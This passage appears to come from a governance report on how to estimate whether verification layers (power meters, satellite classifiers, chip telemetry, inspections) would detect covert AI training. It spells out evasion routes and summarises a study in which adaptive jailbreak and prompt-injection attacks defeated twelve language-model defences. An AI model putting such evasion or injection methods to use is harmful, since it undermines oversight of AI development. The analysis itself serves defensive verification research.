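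Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings in all, and gave their software five minutes of readings from a simulated power meter each time. It detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of the settings, and 88%, 76% and 45% at the other three. The average over all the settings is therefore at least 93%. Detection fell to 27% when the researchers then tried a variant of the most effective disguise, and an operator who had read the paper would use that variant.

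Even the software's 87% detection rate over a full day is an average over runs whose rhythms the simulation drew at random from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. The software did worst on rhythms between about 0.9 and 1.3, and around 40% of runs should fall in that band. If all the runs it missed were in that band, it detected only about 68% of the runs there. The rhythm depends on factors such as the size of the model and how the operator divides the work among chips, so an operator could aim for that band.

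### A perfect score from a satellite classifier

The 10 MW limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give for reliable satellite detection comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. They report that the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

They do not say how many larger sites were in the sample, and the meaning of the 100% depends on that number. Ten detections out of ten would put the lower 95% confidence bound at 74%, while raising that bound to 95% would take 59 detections out of 59. The four misses are weak evidence too, since a program that detects half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

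Nobody had hidden any of these sites for the test. Any such sample also leaves out sites that nobody has found. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. These probably most resemble a hidden site.

A larger sample would not solve this problem. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) compiled 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure from an open map and tested how well seven image-analysis systems could classify them. The top F1 score for data centres was 77.6%. F1 combines the share of real data centres that a system recognises with the share of its identifications that are correct, so this score is compatible with recognising anything from 63% to 100% of the data centres. Each image was also centred on a known facility, so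 the systems did not have to search for it. The score therefore can't confirm or refute Clymer's 100%.

Clymer's result supports only the claim that software can recognise large data centres whose owners are not hiding them. A government that read it could divide 10,000 chips among four sites of about 2.5 MW, each smaller than the largest site the program missed. It could also disguise the cooling equipment, which is the main visible sign. Baker and colleagues think that even if the chips were split, whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work against fairly small clusters. For the satellite layer, an estimator should apply the 100% only to unhidden sites and start again from a wide prior for hidden ones.

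### Defences re-tested by adaptive attackers

Machine learning has a long record of defences that passed their developers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. The early cases involved adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2017 to 2020 as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

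Nasr and colleagues then re-tested 12 newer defences for language models, and attacks got past all of them. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful material, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. A public contest with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on a defence called Spotlighting and 178 on another called Prompt Sandwiching.

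Similar evidence is starting to appear for AI verification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings chips already report about themselves to tell training from other work. The table compares the results for this classifier and the power meter with those for language models.

| What the researchers tested | Result on ordinary or static cases | Result on cases designed to defeat it |
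|---|---|---|
| Most of the 12 language-model defences | Almost no attacks succeeded | More than 90% succeeded |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As few as 1% of attacks succeeded | More than 95% succeeded |
| Chip readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Power meter, five minutes of readings | At least 96% of training runs detected | 27% detected |

These figures do not yield a general correction factor. The attackers in the language-model study had ample computing power and could refine an attack after each failure, and the 12 defences were not a random sample. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases were unexpected kinds of work as well as disguised ones, so disguise may not explain the whole drop. But these results do show that a layer can score almost perfectly on a static test and fail almost completely against an adaptive adversary. An estimator should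 therefore assign a low value to q, the chance that the trials represent real violations, when all the trials are static.

Developers can use known evasions to strengthen a layer, but the change may create new errors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. They also trained a hardened version of their classifier on four disguises they devised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that when other researchers tested the hardened version on new recordings, it caught all three hidden training runs. However, it also misclassified every sample of prefill (the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt) as training.

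In the example case, the state says its chips are doing inference, so that version would constantly raise alarms. Differences between the two teams' equipment may account for some of the errors. The second team also rebuilt the original classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, with fewer measurements and a lower sampling rate, and reached 91% accuracy instead of 97%. New trials of a repaired layer should measure false alarms as well as detection.

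### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to report the lowest detection probability among the tested routes instead of the average. But when each route gets only a few trials, the lowest result is partly due to chance. Suppose a layer detects 80% of attempts on each of five routes, and a red team tries each route ten times. The lowest of the five observed rates will average about 65%. The remedy is to run new trials on the route that looked worst and report the results of those trials.

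The red team should also see the layer's design. Nasr and colleagues make the usual computer security assumption that the attacker knows how the system works, as the government in the example case does. The team should make its attempts after the operators have finalized the layer's settings, and again after each repair.

If the verifier pays a team for each successful evasion, the team will keep using whichever trick works, which reveals little about other routes. Paying for each distinct route encourages the team to look for new ones. The verifier should also pay for serious attempts that fail, because they show where the layer is strong. Recording when each new route appeared helps too, because if several teams in a row have found nothing new, fewer good routes probably remain.

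Some probability still has to be held back for routes that nobody has tried. Let k be the number of tried routes and m the number of untried ones. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, each route is equally likely to be the worst for the verifier. The chance that the worst route is an untried one is then:

u = m / (k + m)

If d_tried is the lowest detection probability among the tried routes, and d_new is the value assumed for an untried route that is worse, the corrected estimate is:

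d = (1 − u)·d_tried + u·d_new

For the power meter, k is 8. Kimpson and colleagues tested the disguises one at a time, so combinations remain untried. They also assumed that equipment between the chips and the meter, such as batteries, does not alter the signal. In a separate test without any disguise, a power supply path that removed at least 90% of the signal near the usual rhythm cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Nobody tested such a path together with a disguise. A cheater might also evade detection by training on chips that do not work in step, since the software looks for the rhythm that working in step produces.

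Suppose the estimator guesses that there are four untried routes, so u is one third, and assumes d_new is 20%. The earlier estimate of 74% for the best disguise then falls to about 56%. It would be 68% with one untried route and 47% with eight.

Nobody can count the routes that nobody has thought of, so m is a judgement, and the estimator should publish it. The formula may also misestimate u, because testers tend to begin with the obvious routes. It makes u too high if those routes are the best ones for a cheater, and too low if the designers have already defended against them. The allowance should not be added to an estimate that already includes surprises. The survival estimate for attestation hardware already includes them, because many of the breaks in that record used routes the designers had not prevented.

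### Limits on real cheaters

These corrections may exaggerate what a government can do. A researcher can fail repeatedly without consequence, but one failed attempt could expose a state. A covert programme must limit how many people know about it, which leaves fewer people to devise evasions. It must also finish in time for the result to be useful.

One way to include these limits is to suppose that a cheater can rehearse only some of the five routes. Each rehearsal reveals that route's detection probability exactly. If every rehearsed route turns out to be worse than 50%, from the cheater's point of view, it uses an unrehearsed one, for which its best guess is 50%. When it rehearses j routes, with j below five, the expected detection probability is:

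(1 − 2^−(j+1)) / (j + 1)

| Routes rehearsed | Expected detection probability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 23% |
| All 5 | 17% |

A cheater who can't rehearse does no better than the average. But with two rehearsals, a cheater can achieve nearly two thirds of the possible reduction in the chance of detection, so the objection is strong only when rehearsal is almost impossible.

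A government can practise evading several layers of verification in private. It can buy the same chips and meters as the verifier and run open-source software on satellite images of its own site. In the 1967 weapons test, the laboratory staff became better at evasion with practice.

Concealment can create new signs of cheating, which is a better reason to expect real cheaters to struggle. Van Etten's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* examined printed patterns designed to stop software from recognising aircraft in overhead images. He trained a second program to look for the patterns themselves, and it found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 images. However, he trained and tested it on the same ten patterns, so this too was a static test. A cheater would design a new pattern, and Van Etten left open whether it could be made hard to spot.

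In small-scale experiments, the best disguise against the power meter required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If that held for the example case, 90 days of disguised training would achieve as much as 47 days of ordinary training. The government could train for longer or use more chips, but either would give the other layers more to detect.

Verification layers that depend on people are the hardest to rehearse against. A government can stage a mock inspection, but it cannot find out in advance which room a real inspector will ask to see or which employee will talk. An estimate nearer the average is therefore easier to defend for inspections and whistleblower programmes than for chip attestation or power monitoring.

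## Allowing for what the inspected state knows about its own layers

Correcting for an adaptive adversary means assuming that the state will cheat and asking which route it will take. But a state that knows how well a layer works at its own site can also decide whether to cheat at all. It may know several things that the verifier does not:

- the layout of the site, including the corners that no camera covers;
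- the supply chain, including who handled the verification equipment on its way there;
- the staff, including who knows about a violation and how loyal they are;
- the maintenance records, which show when sensors fail and what sets off false alarms;
- the results of private rehearsals against identical equipment.

Rehearsals matter most because a state that had rehearsed its attacks would use only the ones that had proved reliable, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Because of this selection effect, the violations a verifier faces are concentrated where the layer is weak and are not a random sample of possible violations.

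### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose the verifier's belief about a layer's detection probability is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.8. Suppose also that the state knows the true value and cheats only if that value is below 0.6. Such a threshold follows from a condition that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, under which a state is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The threshold is the gain divided by the loss, so at 0.6 the state expects to gain 60% as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught.

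The density of Beta(8, 2) is 72x⁷(1 − x), where x is a possible value of the detection probability. The chance that the state cheats is the area below 0.6:

P(cheat) = ∫₀^0.6 72x⁷(1 − x) dx = 9(0.6)⁸ − 8(0.6)⁹ ≈ 0.071

The average detection probability in those cases is:

E[d | cheat] = (1/0.0705) ∫₀^0.6 72x⁸(1 − x) dx = 0.0371/0.0705 ≈ 0.53

The state cheats in about 7% of cases, and the chance of an undetected violation is only 3.3%, so deterrence is better than the 80% detection probability suggests. But when the state does cheat, the layer misses the violation almost half the time, rather than one time in five, because the state would have complied if the layer had been working well.

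| The state cheats if detection is below | Chance that it cheats | Detection if it cheats | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 7% | 53% | 3% |
| 80% | 44% | 69% | 14% |
| Any value (always cheats) | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Someone deciding whether an agreement is worth signing needs the figure in the last column, while someone estimating whether a violation already under way will be detected needs the figure in the column before it.

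The effect grows with the verifier's uncertainty. A Beta(4, 1) belief has the same mean of 0.8 but represents half as much evidence. With the same threshold of 0.6, the chance of cheating rises to 13% and detection given cheating falls to 48%. The effect almost disappears for layers that already look weak. The earlier Beta(1, 4) prior for chip attestation has a mean of 20%. With that prior and the same threshold, a state would cheat 97% of the time, and detection given cheating would be 19%.

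No state knows the true value exactly. Suppose a state starts with the verifier's Beta(8, 2) belief, rehearses ten times, and cheats only if its updated mean is below 0.6. It would then cheat only if the layer caught three or fewer of the ten attempts, which has a 1.5% chance of happening. When the state did cheat, the layer would detect it 53% of the time on average, as before. In this example, imperfect knowledge makes cheating rarer but doesn't make violations easier to detect.

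Some states may not respond to the risk of detection at all. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modelled a verifier who knows the detection probabilities but not the other side's preferences. The other side may be a violator that always cheats, a complier that never does, or a state that good verification can deter. The two kinds of uncertainty can be combined. If the chances of the three types are 5%, 35% and 60%, the overall chance of cheating is 9.2%, and detection given cheating is:

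(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.0371) / 0.0923 ≈ 0.67

The committed violator cheats even where the layer is strong, which moves the average back towards 80%. These calculations also treat one layer as the whole regime, whereas a real state would consider its chance of escaping detection by all the layers together.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen knew both its own cars and the test they had to pass. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected when a test was under way and turned the full emissions controls on only then. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, according to which the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's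 speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure, inputs that "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA's violation notice covered model years 2009 to 2015 and that Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million American cars. Repeating the standard test on more of those cars would not have exposed the software, because it would have recognised the test each time. Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) credits the discovery to West Virginia University, whose independent tests showed that a Jetta and a Passat behaved differently in normal driving. A week after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update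 on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

A data centre's operators could recognise an inspection far more easily than a car can recognise a test, because inspectors have to enter the site. In the example case, a state that paused its hidden training run for a three-day visit would lose about 3% of its 90 days. Trials of announced inspections are therefore a poor guide to the probability of detection unless the red team is also allowed to pause. But the pause may leave a trace. A verifier with a continuous record of the site's power draw could compare the days of the visit with the days before and after it, much as the university compared results from the laboratory with results from the road.

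### Iraq before 1991

Iraq knew where the IAEA's inspectors would look and, more usefully, where they had no right to look. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described procedures that required prior notice and gave inspectors limited authority. Soviet and Hungarian nationals had conducted every inspection in Iraq since 1976. In *Timeline Iraq*, an IAEA account, Baute (2004) concedes that the system had enough loopholes for a secret weapons programme to go undetected for a decade.

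Iraq also chose its methods with outside observers in mind. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, counts at least five approaches to enriching uranium, at a total cost of more than $1 billion. In 1981 Iraqi scientists favoured electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely declassified. They did so partly because the open literature explained it well and the main equipment was on no export-control list, so buying it would attract less suspicion.

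Iraq was equally careful when looking for information. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* describes officials searching the IAEA's own index of nuclear literature for useful reports, then getting copies elsewhere. Ordering through the agency was risky because, as the former programme official Khidhir Hamza put it, "you might get asked questions".

Even after its defeat in 1991, Iraq used its knowledge of what inspectors had already learned to limit what it disclosed. The United Nations required a full declaration. According to the inspector David Kay in Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq's version of 19 April listed no prohibited nuclear material, and an amendment eight days later admitted only to a peaceful research programme and what Iraq had reported to the IAEA before the war. Iraq's centrifuge chief had also taken reports,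 drawings and hardware home, according to CIA's *The Bomb in My Garden*, a review of his memoir.

Iraq's history also offers some support for the deterrence half of the model. Albright, who took part in the inspections, judged that the far stricter monitoring of the 1990s was a powerful deterrent while it lasted. The model predicts this pattern of cheating under weak inspections and holding back under strong ones. But war and sanctions had also changed Iraq's position, and Albright adds that the extent of its nuclear weapons work between the war and late 1998 remains unknown.

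The threshold can also change in a crisis, so an estimate of deterrence made in calm times may not hold. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered the diversion of enriched uranium that was under IAEA safeguards, hoping to build a weapon within six months. Probably a bomb had become more valuable and being caught mattered less to a state already facing war, since the safeguards had not become easier to evade.

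### Equipment the host has handled

Negotiators on nuclear warheads have long faced a version of this problem with measuring instruments. A host will want to examine any instrument before it goes near a warhead, in case it hides a recorder or transmitter. After that, only the host knows whether the instrument has been altered, and the inspector can't be sure that it still works as designed. In the 1967 field test, where the host's staff controlled the laboratory, inspectors caught 4% of the evasions.

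One remedy is to bring several identical instruments, choose at random which to use, and take others apart afterwards. This works poorly for advanced chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* reports that nobody knows how to image such a chip fully without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no tampering in the dismantled chips does not show that the rest are unaltered. The value of sampling also depends on how many chips a state must alter to cheat. Dismantling ten of 1,000 chips at random has an 89% chance of including an altered one if the state has altered 200, but only a 1% chance if the cheat needs just one and the state alters no more.

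The same report concludes that unrestricted physical access by a major power undermines every form of control built into hardware. It advises assuming that any system has weaknesses unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny. An estimator should therefore ask who has had custody of each device, and for how long, before using its factory test results.

Cankaya's draft design tries to remove the need for either side to trust the other's chips. Each side treats any chip it did not make at home as untrusted, even after an inspection. Network taps record the data centre's traffic as short digital fingerprints, which each side computes on its own processors and compares with the other's. Joint inspections cover the simpler analogue parts, while cameras, sensors or guards watch who enters and which devices they touch. The verifier would notice if a state switched off the verification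 equipment, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to make that equipment produce convincing false records. The design still depends on physical security, and Cankaya invites experts to point out its mistakes.

### What the verifier can hide

The verifier also has secrets, such as its intelligence sources, the dates of its inspections and the settings of its sensors. Suppose a meter raises an alarm when a site's power draw exceeds what its declared work can explain by more than a set limit. A state that knows the limit is 10% can hide work that adds 9% without setting off the alarm. If it knows only that the limit is equally likely to be 5% or 10%, it must either accept a 50% chance of an alarm or cut the hidden work almost in half. The state could not learn the setting by rehearsing on a copy of the meter, but it might learn it from a log of past false alarms.

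A defector can also remove the state's advantage. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. Within days Iraq invited the IAEA to Baghdad to receive information it claimed Kamel had ordered withheld. According to Albright, the documents that followed ran to more than 500,000 pages. Iraq presumably expected Kamel to talk and saw little point in hiding what he knew.

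But Kamel defected 14 years after Iraq decided to pursue enrichment, and the example case allows 90 days. Reports can also be wrong. On its tenth inspection in Iraq, the IAEA searched a site where an underground reactor was suspected and found no underground facility. An estimate that relies on informants needs figures for how soon they would speak and how often they would be wrong.

### When secrecy deters and when it protects flaws

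Keeping a layer's detection probability secret helps deter cheating if the layer's reputation is good enough. Suppose the state cannot learn the true probability and shares the verifier's Beta(8, 2) belief. Because the mean of 0.8 exceeds the state's threshold of 0.6, it never cheats, whereas a state that knew the true value would cheat 7% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, secrecy makes cheating more likely. The uninformed state always cheats, while an informed one would comply in the 23% of cases where the detection probability exceeds 0.9. A verifier whose layer is better than its reputation should try to demonstrate the layer's quality.

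Deterrence also requires the state to believe that the verifier will keep checking. Weissenberger's verifier has to commit to a level of detection, because once the state complies, the verifier would be tempted to stop checking and accept everything. A verifier that hides its whole system can't easily demonstrate that commitment. It could instead publish the number of inspections it makes each year and keep the dates secret.

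Secrecy means that fewer outsiders look for flaws. Suppose a layer has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and its detection probability is 90% without the flaw and 20% with it. The average is 69%, so a state that is deterred by any detection probability above 60% will not cheat if it cannot find out whether the flaw exists. A state that can find the flaw by rehearsing will cheat whenever it exists, which is 30% of the time, and 80% of those violations will go undetected. Suppose instead that an open review would always find the flaw, and that engineers could repair it two times in three. The state would then cheat 10% of the time whether or not it could rehearse, because the review would reveal any flaw that engineers could not repair.

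Open review is therefore better only when the state can find the flaw for itself. Chips and meters that a government can buy and take apart should be reviewed openly, while informants, inspection dates and alarm settings are better kept secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly recommends that designers build verification systems in the open, perhaps with rewards for finding flaws, but keep some test content private so that nobody can prepare for it.

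It is hard to keep a test's details from the inspected state when the test has to run on that state's own secrets. The state will want to read the verifier's test code to check that it doesn't copy valuable algorithms. But reading the code could show the state how to write a program that passes the test and still breaks the rules. The report suggests several partial remedies, including assessors from neutral states, but does not resolve the problem.

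*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a cleared or jointly trusted panel for red-team trials whose methods must stay secret. The panel would release only its conclusions and their uncertainty ranges. The paper also proposes that the parties agree in advance on what kind of cheater to test against, disclose who paid for the work, and arrange independent replication. Daley accepts that none of this creates shared assurance if the parties distrust the panel.

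## What years of clean monitoring reports show

Once a layer is in operation, a year without an alarm could mean that the state did not cheat, or that it cheated and the layer missed it. The monitoring reports look the same in both cases, so they cannot show which happened. Supporters of the agreement may still take years of clean reports as evidence that the layer works.

### The clean-record calculation

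Let c be the chance that the state cheats in a given year and d the chance that the layer detects cheating when it happens. If we ignore false alarms, the chance of an alarm that year is cd, so the chance of a clean year is 1 − cd. If the years are independent, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − cd)ⁿ.

Suppose the state has a 2% chance of cheating each year and the estimator starts with a uniform prior on d. After 20 clean years, the mean detection probability is:

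E[d | 20 clean years] = ∫₀¹ x(1 − 0.02x)²⁰ dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.02x)²⁰ dx = 0.384/0.823 ≈ 0.47

Twenty years of clean reports have lowered the mean estimate of the detection probability from 50% to 47%. A layer that detects nothing is certain to produce a clean record, whereas a perfect layer would produce one only 67% of the time, because there is a 33% chance that the state would have cheated at least once and been caught. The clean record is therefore weak evidence against the layer. The estimate would fall to 34% if the yearly chance of cheating were 10%, and would stay at 50% however long the record became if that chance were zero.

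The calculation assumes that the state's decision to cheat doesn't depend on d. Suppose instead that the state knows d, and has a 2% chance of cheating each year if d is below 60% and no chance otherwise. Strong layers then produce clean records by deterring violations, and the mean rises only to 51%.

### Confidence in compliance

A clean record can be better evidence about the state than about the layer. Let p be the initial probability that the state is running a violation that continues from year to year, and suppose that the layer has the same chance d of detecting it each year. Bayes' theorem then gives:

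P(violation | n clean years) = p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The table starts from a 20% probability of a violation:

| What the estimator believes about detection | After 1 clean year | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer detects nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It has a 10% chance each year | 18% | 13% | 3% |
| It has a 50% chance each year | 11% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| It has a 50% chance each year, but there is a 30% chance that it cannot detect this evasion route at all | 14% | 7.4% | 7.0% |

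In the last row, the probability of a violation never falls below about 7%, because a layer that cannot detect violations by that route would produce clean reports indefinitely. A clean record raises confidence in compliance only as far as the estimator has other reasons to trust the layer. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, similarly concluded that inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never establish compliance definitively.

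### Iraq's inspection record before 1991

For years, the IAEA's annual reports stated that the agency had found no diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. The report for 1980 said this was "once again" the case, and the *Annual Report for 1989* (1990) and *Annual Report for 1990* (1991) repeated the finding "as in previous years". These statements covered every state under safeguards, including Iraq. The IAEA printed the report for 1990 in July 1991, the same month Iraq admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme.

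Before the 1991 war, inspectors had seen very little of Iraq. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, they visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and inspected two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together covered little more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the earlier inspectors went under heavy escort to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid what lay behind them. According to Baute's account for the IAEA, most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

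The clean reports may have been true, because they concerned declared material. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, notes that the IAEA announced on 27 November 1990 that inspectors had accounted for all the safeguarded material in Iraq. About three months earlier, Iraq's leaders had ordered a crash programme to turn some of that material into a bomb. Inspectors could check whether the material was still there, but not what Iraq intended to do with it.

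The inspections therefore had a reasonable chance of detecting the removal of declared fuel, but almost none of detecting enrichment in a building that inspectors could not enter. For the hidden enrichment, cd was close to zero whatever c was, so clean years were almost certain. In *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Milhollin (1993) told Congress that the agency had consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary". Milhollin, who ran an advocacy group critical of the agency, agreed that Iraq had cooperated fully at the inspected sites.

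Officials nevertheless treated the record as evidence that safeguards worked. After Israel bombed Iraq's Tamuz-1 reactor in June 1981, Hans Gruemm, the IAEA's head of safeguards, defended the system in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He called experience so far "encouraging" and pointed out that the agency had found no sign of significant diversion since 1962. In 1990 Pakistan's delegate went further, saying that safeguards had "demonstrated" their effectiveness in detecting diversion, according to a United Nations transcript. He noted with satisfaction that the agency had found no anomaly in 1989.

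Gruemm also had a better argument, based on the reactor's design. Making significant amounts of plutonium would have required visible changes to the reactor and a large supply of French fuel, so he concluded that inspectors would certainly have noticed. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Iraqis believed they could have defeated the planned inspections and cameras. The reactor never operated, so neither claim was tested.

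Inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme within two months once they had wider access and better intelligence. In May 1991 Thorne's colleagues visited Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, and noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. In late June, inspectors photographed nearly a hundred vehicles leaving a military camp with enrichment equipment. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme. On 7 July Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

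The agency has since made its conclusions more specific. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007) gives separate findings for each type of safeguards agreement, which makes it easier to see how much access each finding was based on. An AI verifier should go further and state which places, dates and evasion routes each clean report covers.

The strengthened systems deserve more trust, but their records need the same caution. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems, which detected every known attempt at a serious violation. There had been at most a few known attempts, too few to establish a high detection probability, and the count would omit any failure that was never discovered.

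### False alarms and equipment faults

A false alarm takes time and strains goodwill, but it also shows that parts of a layer work. Suppose a power monitor flags an unusual batch of inference and inspectors find that it was legitimate. The sensor collected the reading, an analyst noticed it, and the inspectors resolved it. The verifier also learns how long each step took. This is evidence of how well the layer would detect violations that produce a similar signal, but not of how well it would detect a disguised training run, which might produce no such signal.

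A sudden absence of false alarms can be a sign of a problem with the monitoring. If a monitor has averaged six false alarms a year and they occur independently, the chance of none in a year is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. It is more likely that something has changed, such as a sensor failing, someone raising the alarm threshold, or analysts dismissing alarms without recording them.

Gruemm considered it fortunate that safeguards had produced no false alarm. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that measurement error alone can make nuclear material appear to be missing, so he was probably thinking of public accusations. Records of how inspectors resolved such discrepancies would be better evidence about detection than the annual statement was.

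Fault logs show when a layer could not have detected anything. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting the example case on each day that it works. Over 90 days with no outages, it has a 60% chance of raising an alarm. If it is out of service 30% of the time, the chance falls to 47%, and could be lower still if the state can predict or cause the outages.

The same log should also record when inspectors lose access. In June 1981, bomb damage kept inspectors out of the Tamuz building, and they did not check its fuel until November. A clean result for that year should have included a note about this gap.

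### Violations that other sources reveal

When a defector, an intelligence agency or another layer exposes a violation, the verifier can check whether the layer being assessed had already flagged it, and so count that layer's misses as well as its alarms. If other sources reveal five violations and the layer had flagged three of them, this suggests a detection probability of about 60%, provided that the other sources don't mainly find the violations that are easiest for the layer to detect.

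Iraq's hidden programme is one of those misses, but how much it counts depends on what is being estimated. If inspections had the same chance of detecting the programme each year, its ten undetected years count as ten misses. With a uniform prior, they lower the estimated annual detection probability for that programme from 50% to 8%. For estimating how well inspections would work in another state, the decade is closer to a single miss, because the same blind spot caused the failure every year. A single miss lowers the estimate only to 33%.

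Routine inspections can provide this kind of check on an AI monitor. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a treaty organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing. It would also carry out inspections in response to anomalies or government requests, and routinely visit the most important facilities. The routine visits matter most for estimating detection, because inspectors who went only where the monitor had raised an alarm would not find the violations it missed.

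### Planted violations

A verifier can plant test violations instead of waiting for real ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or other banned item to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. Because the testers know how many items they planted, they can count every miss.

Such data can also show when performance changes. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of airport screeners with a heavy workload. Their detection rate for planted items had fallen by 2% after ten minutes, and it then fell increasingly fast as the shift continued. A record showing only that no one had found a real bomb would not have revealed this decline.

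In the example case, organisers could insert a recording of a training run into the power readings that analysts see. That would test whether analysts recognise the signal and follow up, but not whether a real run would produce a readable signal or whether the sensor would collect it. A data centre in a cooperating state could test those earlier steps by running a real training job without telling the analysts.

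The inspected state would have good reason to object to false evidence about its site, so it would need to agree to the method beforehand. Before each test, the organisers could give a neutral party a sealed description of what they had planted and when. This record would stop a test from leading to an accusation, and it would stop a state caught cheating from claiming that its violation was a test.

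The planted cases also have to be varied. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results to get a large enough sample and using a large library of items that represent real threats. If a verifier keeps reusing one recorded training run, analysts may learn to recognise that recording.

### How many planted cases are enough

The number of planted cases needed each year depends on how quickly old results lose their value. Suppose each result counts for a fraction f of its previous weight after every year. With m new cases a year, the record settles at an effective number of:

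N = m(1 + f + f² + …) = m / (1 − f)

One possible value for f is 0.74, the estimated chance that a new attestation hardware scheme lasts a year without a serious break, based on the record of such hardware. N is then about 3.8 times m.

The next step is to choose how precise the estimate should be. For a 90% range of d ± w, the approximate number of cases required is:

N = 1.645² × d(1 − d) / w²

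If d is about 80% and the verifier wants to estimate it to within ten percentage points either way, N is 43, which takes about 11 planted cases a year. A margin of five points takes about 45 a year. These figures assume independent results and cover one evasion route, so four routes would need about four times as many cases.

Planting one case a month is enough to keep an average detection rate current but may reveal a sudden failure too slowly. Suppose a fault reduces detection of the planted cases from 80% to 20%. If the verifier plants three cases in 90 days and investigates when the layer detects no more than one, it will notice the fault 90% of the time, but it will also investigate a healthy layer in 10% of 90-day periods. If it plants ten cases in 90 days and investigates when the layer detects five or fewer, it will notice the fault 99% of the time and investigate a healthy layer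 only 3% of the time. Planting about 40 cases a year is affordable for inserted recordings but probably not for real training runs.

Even that schedule measures detection only for the evasion routes the organisers thought to plant. If the state finds another route, the layer may keep detecting 80% of the planted cases while missing the real violation.

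## Measuring the effort needed to evade a layer

Some attacks are too expensive or disruptive to stage as a test. No cooperating data centre would let a team extract the signing keys from 1,250 servers to see whether anyone noticed. An estimator can still work out the cost of evasion, which is the money, time or computing a cheater must give up to get past a layer.

Much of the effort needed to evade a layer does not depend on how the cheater behaves. A laboratory can time the extraction of one key, and an engineer can measure how much radio signal escapes from a metal enclosure, even though nobody can observe how often a verifier catches a state that has never tried to cheat. However, an estimate of this effort is of little use until someone compares it with how much effort the state is able and willing to make.

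### Common Criteria attack potential

Common Criteria evaluators measure the effort an attack needs by scoring five factors. The sum of the points is the attack potential. The current rules are in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and the board's corrections, *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), leave the points unchanged.

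| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
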